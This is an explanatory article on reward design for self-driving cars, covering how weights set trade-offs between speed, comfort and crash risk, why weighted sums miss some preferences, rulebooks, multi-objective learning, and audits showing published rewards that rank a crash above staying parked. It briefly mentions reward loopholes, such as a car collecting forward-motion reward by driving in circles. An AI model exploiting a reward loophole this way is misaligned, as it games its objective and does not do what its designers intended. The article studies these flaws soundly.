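# Weighing Speed, Comfort and Safety in Reward Design for Driving: Numeric Weights and Human Comparisons

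## What reward weights are and what they commit a car to

Reward design for automated driving means deciding how to score a drive. A self-driving car could follow many paths at many speeds, and the planner, the part of the driving system that chooses among them, needs a way to compare them. Engineers often use a reward function for this, a rule that gives a number to each step of a drive, and build the system to make the total as high as possible. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Engineers who plan motion by direct calculation tend to minimise a cost function instead. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats the two as equivalent, since a cost is a reward multiplied by minus one.

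A trajectory is the car's path and speed over a stretch of time, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. A policy is the rule by which the car chooses its actions in each situation. Because the same policy may meet an empty road or a swerving van, its score is an average over the trajectories that might result: J(π) = E[G(τ)], where G(τ) is the return of trajectory τ and E is the expected value under policy π. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds a discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. Knox and colleagues leave it out when they assess a reward function, which makes the arithmetic clearer.

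The reward function uses measured quantities called attributes, such as minutes taken, collisions, or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). It usually multiplies each attribute by a number, called a weight, and adds the results. *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the attributes are usually grouped into safety, comfort and efficiency. The weights determine how much of one of these the car will give up for another.

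### A car behind a slow lorry

Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry on a two-lane road. Overtaking would save 2 minutes, cost one hard acceleration and add a probability p of a crash. The reward function subtracts a for every minute, b for every hard manoeuvre and c for every crash:

return = −a × minutes − b × hard manoeuvres − c × crashes

Overtaking changes the expected return by 2a − b − cp compared with staying behind the lorry. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, this is 1.5 − cp, so the car overtakes whenever cp is below 1.5.

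The remaining weight, c, is the penalty for a crash. An engineer who feels that a crash is far worse than a lost minute might set c = 100. The car will then overtake whenever the added risk of a crash is below 1.5%, which at the limit means one crash in about 67 such manoeuvres. For the car to stay behind the lorry when the added risk is one in a million, c has to be above 1.5 million.

The car's decisions depend only on the ratios between the weights, so multiplying all three by ten changes nothing. The ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between the attributes they measure. Here b/a = 0.5 means that a hard acceleration counts as much as half a minute of delay, and c/a = 100 means that a crash counts as much as an hour and forty minutes of delay. If c is raised to 1.5 million, a crash counts as much as nearly three years of delay. The weights commit the car to these trade-offs even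 if the person who chose them never considered them.

Published coefficients convert in the same way. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark study of driving policies, lists the coefficients of two reward functions. The fuller one uses 3.0 for collisions, 0.05 for comfort and 0.000025 for each time step. If these are plain multipliers, one collision counts as much as 60 units of discomfort, or 120,000 time steps, which is three hours and twenty minutes at ten steps a second. Other terms in the same function also affect speed, so the time coefficient is only part of the penalty for a slower drive. The simpler function sets both the comfort and time coefficients to zero, so a smooth drive scores no better than a violent one if both reach the goal without hitting anything or leaving the road.

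When reward terms form a single sum, each weight matters only relative to the others, which is easy to forget when tuning. *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (2026) makes comfort-first and speed-first versions of one driving system by changing the reward weights, but holds the weights for collisions and for staying on the drivable area fixed to protect safety. In a single sum, raising the other weights still makes a collision count for less by comparison. In the lorry example, if c stays at 100 but a is doubled for a passenger in a hurry, the car now overtakes at any risk up to 3.5%.

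*Driving is a Game* (2025) provides evidence that weights matter less than this suggests. Its planner used weights of −1.5 for collisions, 0.9 for progress and 0.15 for comfort. Changing the weights made little difference to its performance on a set of hard test scenarios, while removing whole terms made it noticeably worse. This is consistent with the lorry example, where if p is one in a million, every c from zero to 1.5 million produces the same overtaking manoeuvre. A weight changes behaviour only where two options score nearly the same, so a benchmark with few such cases will show little difference. A stable benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the exchange rates are right.

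### Units and normalisation

If we measure the journey in seconds instead of minutes but keep the same weights, overtaking saves 120 units of time instead of 2, and the gain becomes 119.5 − 100p. That is positive even at p = 1, so the car would overtake even if a crash were certain.

The choice of units can also act as an implicit weight. In the comfort mode of *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), two terms for keeping a safe gap have weights of 2 and 1.5, while jerk squared is subtracted with no multiplier. The speed term is worth at most 1.5 per step. If jerk is measured in metres per second cubed, a jerk of about 1.2 cancels that maximum; if it is measured in feet per second cubed, the penalty for the same motion is nearly eleven times as large. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*,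 found that most of the driving rewards they reviewed just add their terms, which amounts to giving each a weight of one in whatever units it uses. They also observe that a hand-set collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other terms.

Designers commonly normalise the attributes, dividing each by a base value so that all of them run over similar ranges. This moves the choice from the weight to the base value. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Autonomous Driving Based on Cooperative Vehicle Infrastructure System* describes a car whose acceleration reaches 3 m/s² and whose jerk reaches 60 m/s³, with a recommended comfort limit of 2.94 m/s³ for jerk. Dividing jerk by 60 gives a value of 0.05 at the comfort limit, while dividing it by 2.94 gives 1, so the same weight penalises jerk about twenty times as heavily. The same paper's penalty for driving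 too fast over rough road divides the squared excess speed by the square of the deviation the designers will tolerate, so halving that tolerance quadruples the penalty.

The phrase "equal weights" can therefore mislead. *EvaDrive* (2025) gives a weight of 0.2 to each of five subscores, including collisions, progress and comfort, and describes this as spreading importance equally. If each subscore runs from 0 to 1, a wholly uncomfortable ride is as bad as a collision under this setting, which is hardly what a passenger would understand by equal importance. The paper also lists its five weights in two different orders, and under one of them the setting labelled "comfort-focused" gives progress the largest weight.

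Discounting can also reduce the effective weight on time. With a factor of 0.99 applied ten times a second, a reward one minute away keeps about a quarter of one per cent of its value, so minutes saved at the end of a journey count for almost nothing compared with a jolt now.

Knox and colleagues suggest money as a common unit, which would let designers add attributes together without weights. They cite the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which the department uses to price small reductions in the risk of death and which was $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose the crash behind the lorry would kill one person and a minute of the passenger's time is worth 50 cents. Then c is about 23 million minutes, and the car stays put at any risk above roughly one in 15 million. The result is only as reliable as the prices, and someone still has to price a hard acceleration.

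### Why the objectives conflict, and why comfort is hard to count

Changing the units does not remove the trade-off between speed, comfort and safety. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that risk rises as soon as a car starts moving, yet a car that never moves is useless. Speed conflicts with comfort because sideways acceleration in a given bend grows with the square of speed, so driving 10% faster produces 21% more of it. Safety and comfort conflict in emergencies. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained in simulation without comfort limits avoided collisions by braking sharply and steering hard at the last second, with motions more extreme than those of even aggressive human drivers. A comfort penalty only partly restrains this. They write that comfort then "competes with progress through a tunable weight", which makes violations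 rarer but not impossible. They instead restricted the actions available to the car, which brought comfort violations below 1%. A designer must still choose the limits, and the set they drew on has separate ones for public transport, normal driving and aggressive driving.

Those limits are unsettled because comfort has no agreed measure. Abouelazm and colleagues found no established standard suited to a reward function; the prevailing industry norm evaluates vibration reaching the passenger's spine. Researchers use thresholds instead, but these differ. *Impact analysis of cooperative perception on the performance of automated driving* treats jerk below 1 m/s³ and acceleration below 2 m/s² as comfortable, whereas the jerk limit given above is 2.94 m/s³.

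*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) tested such numbers on 23 people, who sat in a moving simulator with their eyes closed and rated 136 short pulses of motion. Discomfort rose with acceleration. For forward motion, the "so-so" band ended at about 1.2 m/s², and 2 m/s², the edge of comfort in the other paper, fell in the "very bad" band. Higher jerk was slightly more comfortable on average, though the effect was reversed for six participants. The pulses with the highest jerk were also the briefest, so the researchers do not rule out that harsher jerks increase discomfort. Many driving rewards penalise jerk on the assumption that passengers dislike it, but this experiment did not support that assumption.

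Passengers can feel other kinds of discomfort even when a ride stays within these thresholds. Motion sickness in cars comes mainly from slow horizontal motion and is worst below 0.2 cycles per second, according to *Frequency Shaping-Based Control Framework for Reducing Motion Sickness in Autonomous Vehicles*. A sideways sway of 0.5 m/s² at 0.15 cycles per second has a peak jerk of about 0.5 m/s³, so it stays within every limit mentioned so far. The thresholds also don't measure the passenger's state of mind. In *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people over 60 after a ride through Delft in a vehicle that appeared to drive itself while a hidden driver steered. They found that psychological comfort and physical discomfort could occur together on the same ride.

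The weight b applies only to "hard" manoeuvres, so somebody has to define "hard", and that definition also affects how much crash risk the car accepts. If the threshold is 2 m/s² and the car overtakes the lorry at 1.8 m/s², the comfort penalty does not apply and the break-even rises from 1.5 to 2. With c = 100, the accepted crash risk rises by a third, from 1.5% to 2%.

Some of that danger falls on people who are not in the car. An oncoming driver shares the risk without gaining the two minutes that the passenger saves. Knox and colleagues list pedestrians, cyclists, residents, manufacturers, taxi firms, regulators and society at large among those with a stake in a drive, and expect the weight given to their interests to vary between vehicles and regions. A single c covers all of their losses. It also treats every crash alike unless the designer separates them. Abouelazm and colleagues note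 that a flat penalty is the same for a scrape at walking pace and for hitting a pedestrian at speed.

### Asking for a comparison instead

People can also express what they want without writing weights, by judging which of two trajectories is better. For example, a person might be asked to choose between staying behind the lorry and overtaking it, with an added crash risk of one in a thousand. If she prefers to wait, then with a and b as before, her c is above 1,500. If she would overtake when the added risk is one in 100,000, her c is below 150,000. More answers narrow the range, and software can fit weights to thousands of them.

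Knox and colleagues give the main reason to use human comparisons. People find it difficult to score trajectories consistently with utility theory, the mathematical account of rational choice, but judging one trajectory better than another is "sometimes easy". It can be hard when the trajectories differ in crash risk, because two recordings without a crash can look equally safe even if the probability of a crash, p, was one in a hundred in one and one in ten million in the other. A viewer learns the difference only if somebody tells her.

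The case for comparisons rests on two claims. The first is that people choose weights that imply exchange rates they would reject if they saw them spelled out. Abouelazm and colleagues give some reason to expect this when they remark that engineers who tune driving weights by hand have no intuitive guidelines for the balance. The second is that people's choices between drives are a more reliable guide to what they want than the weights they write down. The first claim could be true and the second false, since a person who cannot say how many minutes of delay avoiding a crash is worth may be no better at showing it by choosing between two drives.

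## What a weighted sum can and cannot express

A passenger may know what kind of ride she wants and still find no weights that produce it. Her preferences may not fit any single score, or they may fit one that is not a weighted sum. People often confuse these two problems when they discuss reward design, but a different formula for the score would solve the second.

### When a single score exists

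In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what has to be true of a person's preferences before one number can represent them. Their theory deals with lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Overtaking the lorry is a lottery between a quicker journey and a crash. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate the four conditions, or axioms, for reinforcement learning:

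- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity.* If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- *Independence.* If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.
- *Continuity.* If she ranks A above B and B above C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

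When all four conditions hold, and only then, there is a function u that gives every outcome a number, its utility, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

If A is overtaking the lorry safely, B is staying behind it and C is crashing, continuity guarantees a break-even crash risk, such as 1.5% in the lorry example, at which overtaking and staying behind are equally good. A passenger who would not accept any crash risk, however small, to save two minutes rejects continuity, and no finite crash penalty c can represent her preferences. Few people who travel by car follow that rule, since every trip carries some risk of a crash.

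The evidence against the independence axiom is stronger. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the axiom rules out risk-sensitive goals. They cite the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break the axiom by putting extra value on certainty. Similarly, a passenger might give up more time to cut her crash risk from one in a million to zero than from five in a million to four, although the two reductions are worth the same under expected utility.

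Abel and colleagues also question completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be ranked or judged equal. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that have no common measure. Suppose a passenger cannot say whether ten minutes of her time outweigh a cyclist's fright. If she were indifferent between the two, one extra second would decide it. If she still cannot say after that second is added, she has no ranking of the two for a score to represent.

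Bowling and colleagues answer the evidence of human irrationality by separating the goal a person states from her behaviour in pursuing it. With this distinction, the theorem can still describe what a careful designer could write down. The distinction helps less when software infers a reward function from people's choices, because those choices may violate the axioms.

### When the score is a weighted sum

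The theorem allows u to depend on the whole drive in any way. The usual driving reward is much more restrictive, because it sums over both time and attributes.

Adding over time requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. With the other four, it is equivalent to

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where t is the first step of a drive, h is the rest of it, r(t) is the reward for that step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose that γ is 1 and the step t is a hard jolt. The axiom then makes one certain jolt exactly as good as an even chance of two jolts or none. A passenger who minds the second jolt more than the first, because the first has already made her queasy, would take the single jolt. No permitted discount can represent her, since the formula makes a second jolt cost γ times as much as the first and therefore never more. Designers can get round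 this by giving the reward function a memory, so that it charges more for a jolt if one has already occurred.

Punctuality creates a similar problem. If a passenger wants a predictable arrival time as well as a short journey, the car should slow down after a run of green lights and speed up after a run of red ones. A reward that depends only on the latest step cannot produce this behaviour unless the car's record of its situation includes the time gained or lost so far.

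Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the standard work on multi-attribute utility theory, sets out the conditions under which utility can be written as a sum over attributes. The central condition is additive independence, which holds when a person's ranking of lotteries depends only on the probabilities for each attribute taken separately, not on how the attributes are combined. One way to test it is to offer a passenger a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives her either a quick, smooth ride or a slow, rough one, and the second gives her either a quick, rough ride or a slow, smooth one. Both tosses have a fifty-fifty chance of a quick ride and a fifty-fifty chance of a smooth one, so any additive score rates them equally. A passenger who dreads a ride that is both slow and rough will prefer the second toss, which means her utility is not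 additive.

Additive independence still allows the utility of each attribute to follow a curve, so the tenth minute of delay may be worse than the first. A single weight on minutes further assumes that every minute counts the same.

A weighted sum can also fail when no lotteries are involved, because it fixes the exchange rate between two attributes whatever the value of a third. A passenger would not accept a jolt to stop one metre further back at a red light, but she would accept almost any jolt to do so if a child were in the road. With one weight for jerk and one for clearance, the exchange rate is the same in both situations. If engineers tune the weights for red lights, the car stops closer to the child than the passenger would like, and if they tune them for the child, it brakes too hard at every red light.

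Her preferences may satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, in which case a single score can represent them. A designer could write that score by switching off the jerk term in an emergency, but would then have to define an emergency, which requires another threshold.

Some published rewards contain interactions of this kind. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty for a collision at 0.5 + 0.5 × v/v_max, where v is the car's speed on impact and v_max is its top speed, and then scales it by a common weight. This term penalizes speed only if the car crashes, which no fixed weight on speed could do.

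### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose a car has three policies, each scored on speed and comfort. Policy A scores (10, 0), policy B (4, 4) and policy C (0, 10). One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Neither A nor C dominates B, since A is less comfortable and C is slower. B is therefore on the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

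If speed has weight w and comfort has weight 1 − w, A scores 10w, B scores 4 and C scores 10(1 − w):

| Weight on speed | A | B | C | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | C |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.1 | C |
| 0.51 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.9 | A |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | A |

Either A or C always scores at least 5, so B never wins. On a graph of speed against comfort, each pair of weights sets the slope of a straight line, and the best policy is the last one the line touches as it slides outwards. B lies below the line that joins A and C, so the sliding line always touches A or C last. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the same is true of any policy in a concave part of the Pareto front.

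An engineer who tunes w in small steps will see the car switch abruptly at w = 0.5 from a slow, comfortable ride to a fast, rough one. She could easily conclude that the car has no moderate policy.

Comparisons can show that a score has the wrong form, which no amount of tuning its weights would reveal. Suppose a passenger prefers B to A and also prefers B to C. A weighted sum agrees with her first answer only if the weight on comfort is more than 1.5 times the weight on speed, and with her second only if the weight on speed is more than 1.5 times the weight on comfort. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, so a weighted sum cannot represent her preferences.

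The weighted sum has a good defense if the car may mix policies at random. A car that tosses a coin before each ride to choose between A and C averages (5, 5), which beats B on both objectives. With such mixing, the front of average scores has no dents and no longer includes B. The mixture is better for a fleet operator who cares about total energy use and total hours over thousands of trips.

However, each ride in the mixture is either fast and miserable or smooth and very slow, so the passenger never experiences the average. If she judges a ride by whichever of speed and comfort is worse, B scores 4 every time and the mixture scores 0 every time. The mixture would score 5 if speed and comfort were each averaged across rides before taking the smaller. Her rule gives each ride a single number and can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but it is not a weighted sum.

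How often real driving policies lie in such dents has to be measured. Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, scored recorded moments of automated driving in Washington, D.C., for safety, efficiency and smoothness of motion, and found that other moments dominated all but 43 (0.23%). But the moments came from different traffic conditions, and a car in a crowded junction could not have chosen the open road that made another moment score well. The result therefore does not show which policies were available in any one situation.

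### Limits in place of weights

Instead of weighting comfort, a designer can require a comfort score of at least 4 and ask for the fastest policy that meets this requirement. Policy A doesn't meet it. B and C both do, and the car now chooses B because B has a speed of 4 and C has a speed of 0.

Learning algorithms often handle such a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. They maximise

speed + λ × (comfort − 4)

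and adjust λ as training goes on, raising it while comfort is below the floor and lowering it while comfort is above. At λ = 0 the car learns A, which misses the floor, so λ rises. A scores 10 − 4λ, C scores 6λ and B scores 4 throughout. When λ reaches 1, A and C tie at 6. Slightly above 1, the car switches to C, comfort overshoots the floor, λ falls and the car returns to A. If it ends up driving as A 60% of the time and as C 40% of the time, it averages (6, 4) and meets the floor exactly.

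The multiplier is therefore a weight computed by the algorithm, and it trades one point of speed for one point of comfort. It fails to select B for the same reason a hand-written weight does. The designer gets B only by requiring every ride, rather than the average, to reach a comfort score of 4.

Unlike a weight, a limit such as one crash per ten million kilometres is something regulators can debate and check against records. The multiplier then gives the minutes of delay needed for the last bit of safety. But the designer still has to choose the limit, which is hard. When traffic changes, a weighted sum lets the level of risk change, because it fixes only how much delay is accepted to reduce risk. Under a constraint, that trade-off changes instead, to keep risk at the limit.

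Bowling and colleagues show that constraints on averages can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose the limit is one crash per million trips. A fast policy saves ten minutes a trip with 1.5 crashes per million, and a slow one saves two minutes with 0.5. The fast policy exceeds the limit, so the slow one ranks higher. Now suppose a coin flip determines whether the car makes the trip or stays parked. This halves both crash rates, so both policies fall within the limit and the fast one ranks higher. Staying parked half the time allows the car to take more risk when it drives. This is a stronger objection to constraints on averages than to the independence axiom, because the coin flip does not make fast driving any safer.

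### Strict priorities and rulebooks

In a weighted sum, many small penalties can outweigh the penalty for a crash. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind an obstacle, where a human driver would wait. The penalty for lack of progress accumulates until it exceeds the penalty for a collision, so the car drives into the obstacle. If the penalty is 0.1 per second for waiting and 100 for a crash, the car will crash when the expected wait is longer than about 17 minutes.

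A strict priority order prevents this by allowing no trade-offs between priorities. It ranks trajectories by safety first, by progress only if they tie on safety, and by comfort only if they tie on both. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, by first letter, then by second.

Taken literally, the rule means that no gain in progress justifies any added risk. The car would never overtake the lorry, or even set off, since leaving the kerb adds some risk. Weights cannot reproduce this rule, because whatever c is, the car still overtakes when the added risk is below 1.5/c. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no other single number can represent a lexicographic order either. Where risk and journey time both vary continuously, every level of risk would need its own separate stretch of the number line for its possible journey times, and there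 are more levels of risk than the line can hold separate stretches.

Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, developed a more flexible version called a rulebook, described in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019). Each rule assigns every trajectory a number, which is zero if the trajectory complies and higher the worse the violation. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs unranked. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that y breaks more badly than x does.

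In the rulebook example, an obstacle is in the car's lane. The car can halt behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or take a short or long detour across the lane line to leave more room. The rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest and path length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between and neither above the other. Halting is then the worst choice, and the short detour beats the long one, but the rulebook does not rank squeezing past against either detour. The car squeezes past if developers put lane keeping above clearance, and takes the short detour if they put clearance first. The ranking is deliberately incomplete so that a regulator can fix some priorities and leave the rest to developers, and it therefore violates the completeness axiom.

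Ranked rules still require numeric choices. Censi and colleagues allow developers to merge two rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. Their clearance rule also needs a minimum distance, which someone must choose. A car that passes at that distance complies just as fully as one that passes three times further away, so lower-priority rules can decide between them. Without a tolerance of this kind, a car that puts safety first could not move at all.

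A ranking can also imply an extreme trade-off. Censi and colleagues put avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ahead of avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits an object in its own lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Applied strictly, this ranking would also make the car accept a violent crash caused by someone else to avoid a slight one that it would cause itself.

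Weights can exactly represent a strict ranking of rules if each rule counts only as kept or broken. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a driving benchmark that reports good agreement between its rulebooks and human judgements, uses powers of two as weights. In a fully ranked rulebook of four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Because 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, breaking the top rule counts as worse than breaking the other three together. The total leaves out how badly each rule was broken, which the benchmark measures separately, for example by the kinetic energy involved in a collision.

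Abouelazm and colleagues also turned a hierarchy back into a weighted sum, but kept the terms continuous. They scaled each term from 0 to 1 and multiplied the weight by a constant β, less than 1, at each step down the hierarchy. If β were 0.5, comfort, two levels below progress, would have a quarter of its weight, so a large gain in comfort could outweigh a small loss of progress. Rulebooks usually rank progress lowest, but they moved it up because a car that learns with too little weight on progress may never move. In simulated junctions without traffic lights, their reward function cut collision rates by 21% on average compared with the baseline rewards. It also included a new measure of risk, so the improvement can't be attributed to the hierarchy alone.

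### Postponing the choice of weights

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the car receives a separate reward for each objective at each step and learns policies for many different trade-offs. Someone chooses one of these policies after training.

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) applied this to a simulated lorry on a three-lane motorway. It uses three rewards, all measured in money. The first is the revenue from finishing the trip minus the cost of any collision, and the other two are the driver's wages and the cost of energy, both counted as negatives. Equal weights therefore maximise expected profit. Unequal weights make sense if local wages or energy prices differ from those in training, or if the operator wants more safety than the collision cost implies.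 A single policy takes the weights as an input, so the operator can change them without retraining it.

The training method tries the weights at which the policies found so far leave the most room for improvement. Applied to the three policies above, it would first put all the weight on speed and find A, then put all the weight on comfort and find C. A and C tie at equal weights, so it would try those next. No policy scores more than 5 at those weights, so the search would end without finding B. Pathare and colleagues aim for a convex coverage set, which contains one best policy for every set of weights and therefore leaves out policies in dents. Keeping the rewards separate helps the passenger who wants B only if the final choice uses a rule other than a weighted sum, such as picking the policy whose smaller score is highest.

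Postponing the choice lets an operator choose between policies after seeing how the car drives under each one, which is closer to making a comparison than to writing weights in advance. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which a system computes a range of policies, a person or program selects one, and an overseer reviews the results and adjusts the selection.

### The dispute over scalar reward

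Researchers began to dispute publicly in 2021 whether one number is enough. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence and the abilities that go with it, in animals and in machines. They define reward as a scalar, a single number, and say that it can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" as well as attitudes to risk. They treat multi-objective learning as a special case and argue that a solution to the general problem will also solve the special ones.

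Vamplew and colleagues argue the reverse, that methods for lists of rewards are the general ones because a single reward is a list with one entry. In their example, the designers of a self-driving car have to balance travel time and energy use against harm to passengers, other people, animals and property. Engineers are usually not ethicists or lawyers, and they may not be the ones held accountable for the result. If the system keeps the objectives separate, other people can see which trade-offs are available and, after an accident, find out which one the car made.

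This practical case holds even if the right scalar exists, because the total doesn't show how the objectives were traded off. The mathematical objections differ in scope. Policies in dents are a problem only for linear weights, since the smaller of speed and comfort is also a scalar and it selects B, whereas strict priorities are a problem for every scalar. The two papers also address different questions. Silver and colleagues ask what could give rise to intelligence, and they note that this differs from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that rewards can represent every goal.

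Formal work has concentrated on the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal can be expressed as maximizing total expected reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, where a Markov reward is one that depends only on the latest step. It also gives efficient algorithms for deciding whether a task is expressible. Suppose a car should charge at exactly one of two stations. Stopping at either must score higher than stopping at neither, so each stop needs a positive reward, but then stopping at both scores highest. The problem disappears if the reward can depend on whether the car has already charged.

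Bowling and colleagues then showed that a Markov reward can represent a goal exactly when the goal satisfies the five axioms. They discuss a taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use, and conclude that a list of rewards can express more than a scalar only by breaking at least one axiom. Anyone who insists on a list for the taxi therefore has to say which axiom to give up, which for strict priorities is continuity.

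Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that scalar Markov rewards cannot express most multi-objective, risk-sensitive or modal tasks. Modal tasks concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as a requirement that a car always be able to stop within the distance it can see. "Most" here refers to all mathematically possible tasks, so the result does not show how many of car designers' actual goals are inexpressible. A designer can also fix some failures by adding inputs to the reward, such as a count of earlier jolts or the current stopping distance. Added inputs do not help with strict priorities or with a limit on a fleet's average crash rate, which depends on all the trips together rather than on what happens in any one trip.

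## Audits of published driving rewards and benchmark scores

Researchers who train driving policies usually publish their reward functions, so anyone can work out the trade-offs in them. Knox and colleagues did this for 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected venues that specialise in automated driving. They arbitrarily picked ten for close study and wrote to the authors for missing details. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a drive.

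The audit used eight sanity checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a real fault. It may reward a way of driving instead of the result, rank two drives in an order that nobody would accept, allow more risk than people accept, or contain a loophole, such as a reward for forward motion that the car can collect by driving in circles. The other four checks cover warning signs: an outcome the reward leaves out, an outcome it counts twice, weights tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

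### Crashing halfway or staying parked

One check compares the returns of two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Everyone with a stake in the matter would presumably prefer the parked car, so it should have the higher return. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions (the tenth came from a task in which collisions appeared to be impossible). Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

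The original reward function for CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, gives one point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage. According to the audit, damage runs from 0 to 1, so one metre of progress offsets the penalty for wrecking 50,000 cars. Drifting completely into the other lane subtracts 2 points, which is 100,000 times the penalty for wrecking the car. Another reward function, from a system called CIRL, subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle but adds the car's speed in km/h ten times a second, so a car travelling at 60 km/h earns 100 points in about a sixth of a second.

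Here are the estimated returns for those two, for one from a 2020 urban driving system, and for the two that passed the test.

| Reward function | Parked | Crash halfway | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original (2017) | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| CIRL (2018) | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Urban driving (2020) | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Occluded intersections (2018) | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |

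These returns depend on assumptions about speed and route length (often 1 km), but the orderings are robust. For example, CIRL's reward function ranks the crash higher on any route longer than about 61 metres if the other assumptions stay the same. One of the seven failures is excusable because the reward function was written for a racing video game.

### The indifference point

A certain crash is an easy case. When people decide whether to set off, they weigh a probable arrival against a small chance of a crash, and the audit's next check tests how a reward function makes that choice. By the continuity axiom, there is some probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

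G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

This is easier to judge as a distance. At probability p, there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the car also covers half a route before it crashes. The indifference point, in kilometres per crash, is therefore

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

Suppose that staying parked scores 0, a successful drive scores 100, and a crash subtracts 100. A car that crashes halfway has already earned 50, so its return is 50 − 100 = −50. The break-even success rate is then p = 50/150 = 1/3, or one successful trip for every two crashes. On a 10 km route, the formula gives (0.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 10 km per crash. Under this reward function, driving has a higher average return than staying parked for any car that crashes less than once every 10 km.

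If the crash penalty is c instead of 100, the same steps give an indifference point of c/10 kilometres. In general, when parking scores zero and the reward builds up evenly along the route, the indifference point is the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. A designer who wants at least 2,000 km between crashes would need c = 20,000 here. A penalty for standing still lowers the indifference point. If parking scored −50 and c were still 100, p would fall to zero, and a guaranteed crash halfway along the route would score the same as staying at the kerb.

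Knox and colleagues applied the formula to the two reward functions that had passed the first test. The one for occluded intersections, where the car cannot see all the approaching traffic, is indifferent at 0.11 km per crash. LeTS-Drive, which trains a car to move through crowds, is indifferent at 1.02 km. (The audit's appendix prints LeTS-Drive's crash return as −516, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The result of 1.02 km matches the −2,342 in the table.)

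For comparison, the audit estimated how far American drivers travel between police-reported crashes. The shortest distance was for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, calculated by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Under LeTS-Drive's reward function, the most cautious of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as these drivers and still count as acceptable.

The comparison is rough, partly because police reports miss minor bumps while a simulator counts every contact. Both surviving reward functions also come from short, dangerous stretches of road, and the audit assumed a 40-metre route for LeTS-Drive. But a 1 km route with the same returns would raise LeTS-Drive's indifference point only to about 26 km, and the drunk teenager's figure is still nearly 80 times larger.

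### The case for a small crash penalty

There is a practical reason to keep the crash penalty low. An untrained car drives badly, so under a severe penalty it may correctly learn that not driving scores higher. In the 10 km example, suppose the untrained car crashes on half its trips. With c = 20,000, the expected return from driving is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (50 − 20,000) = −9,925. Parking scores 0, so the car parks and never gets the practice it needs. With c = 100, the expected return from driving is 25, so the car keeps driving and learning.

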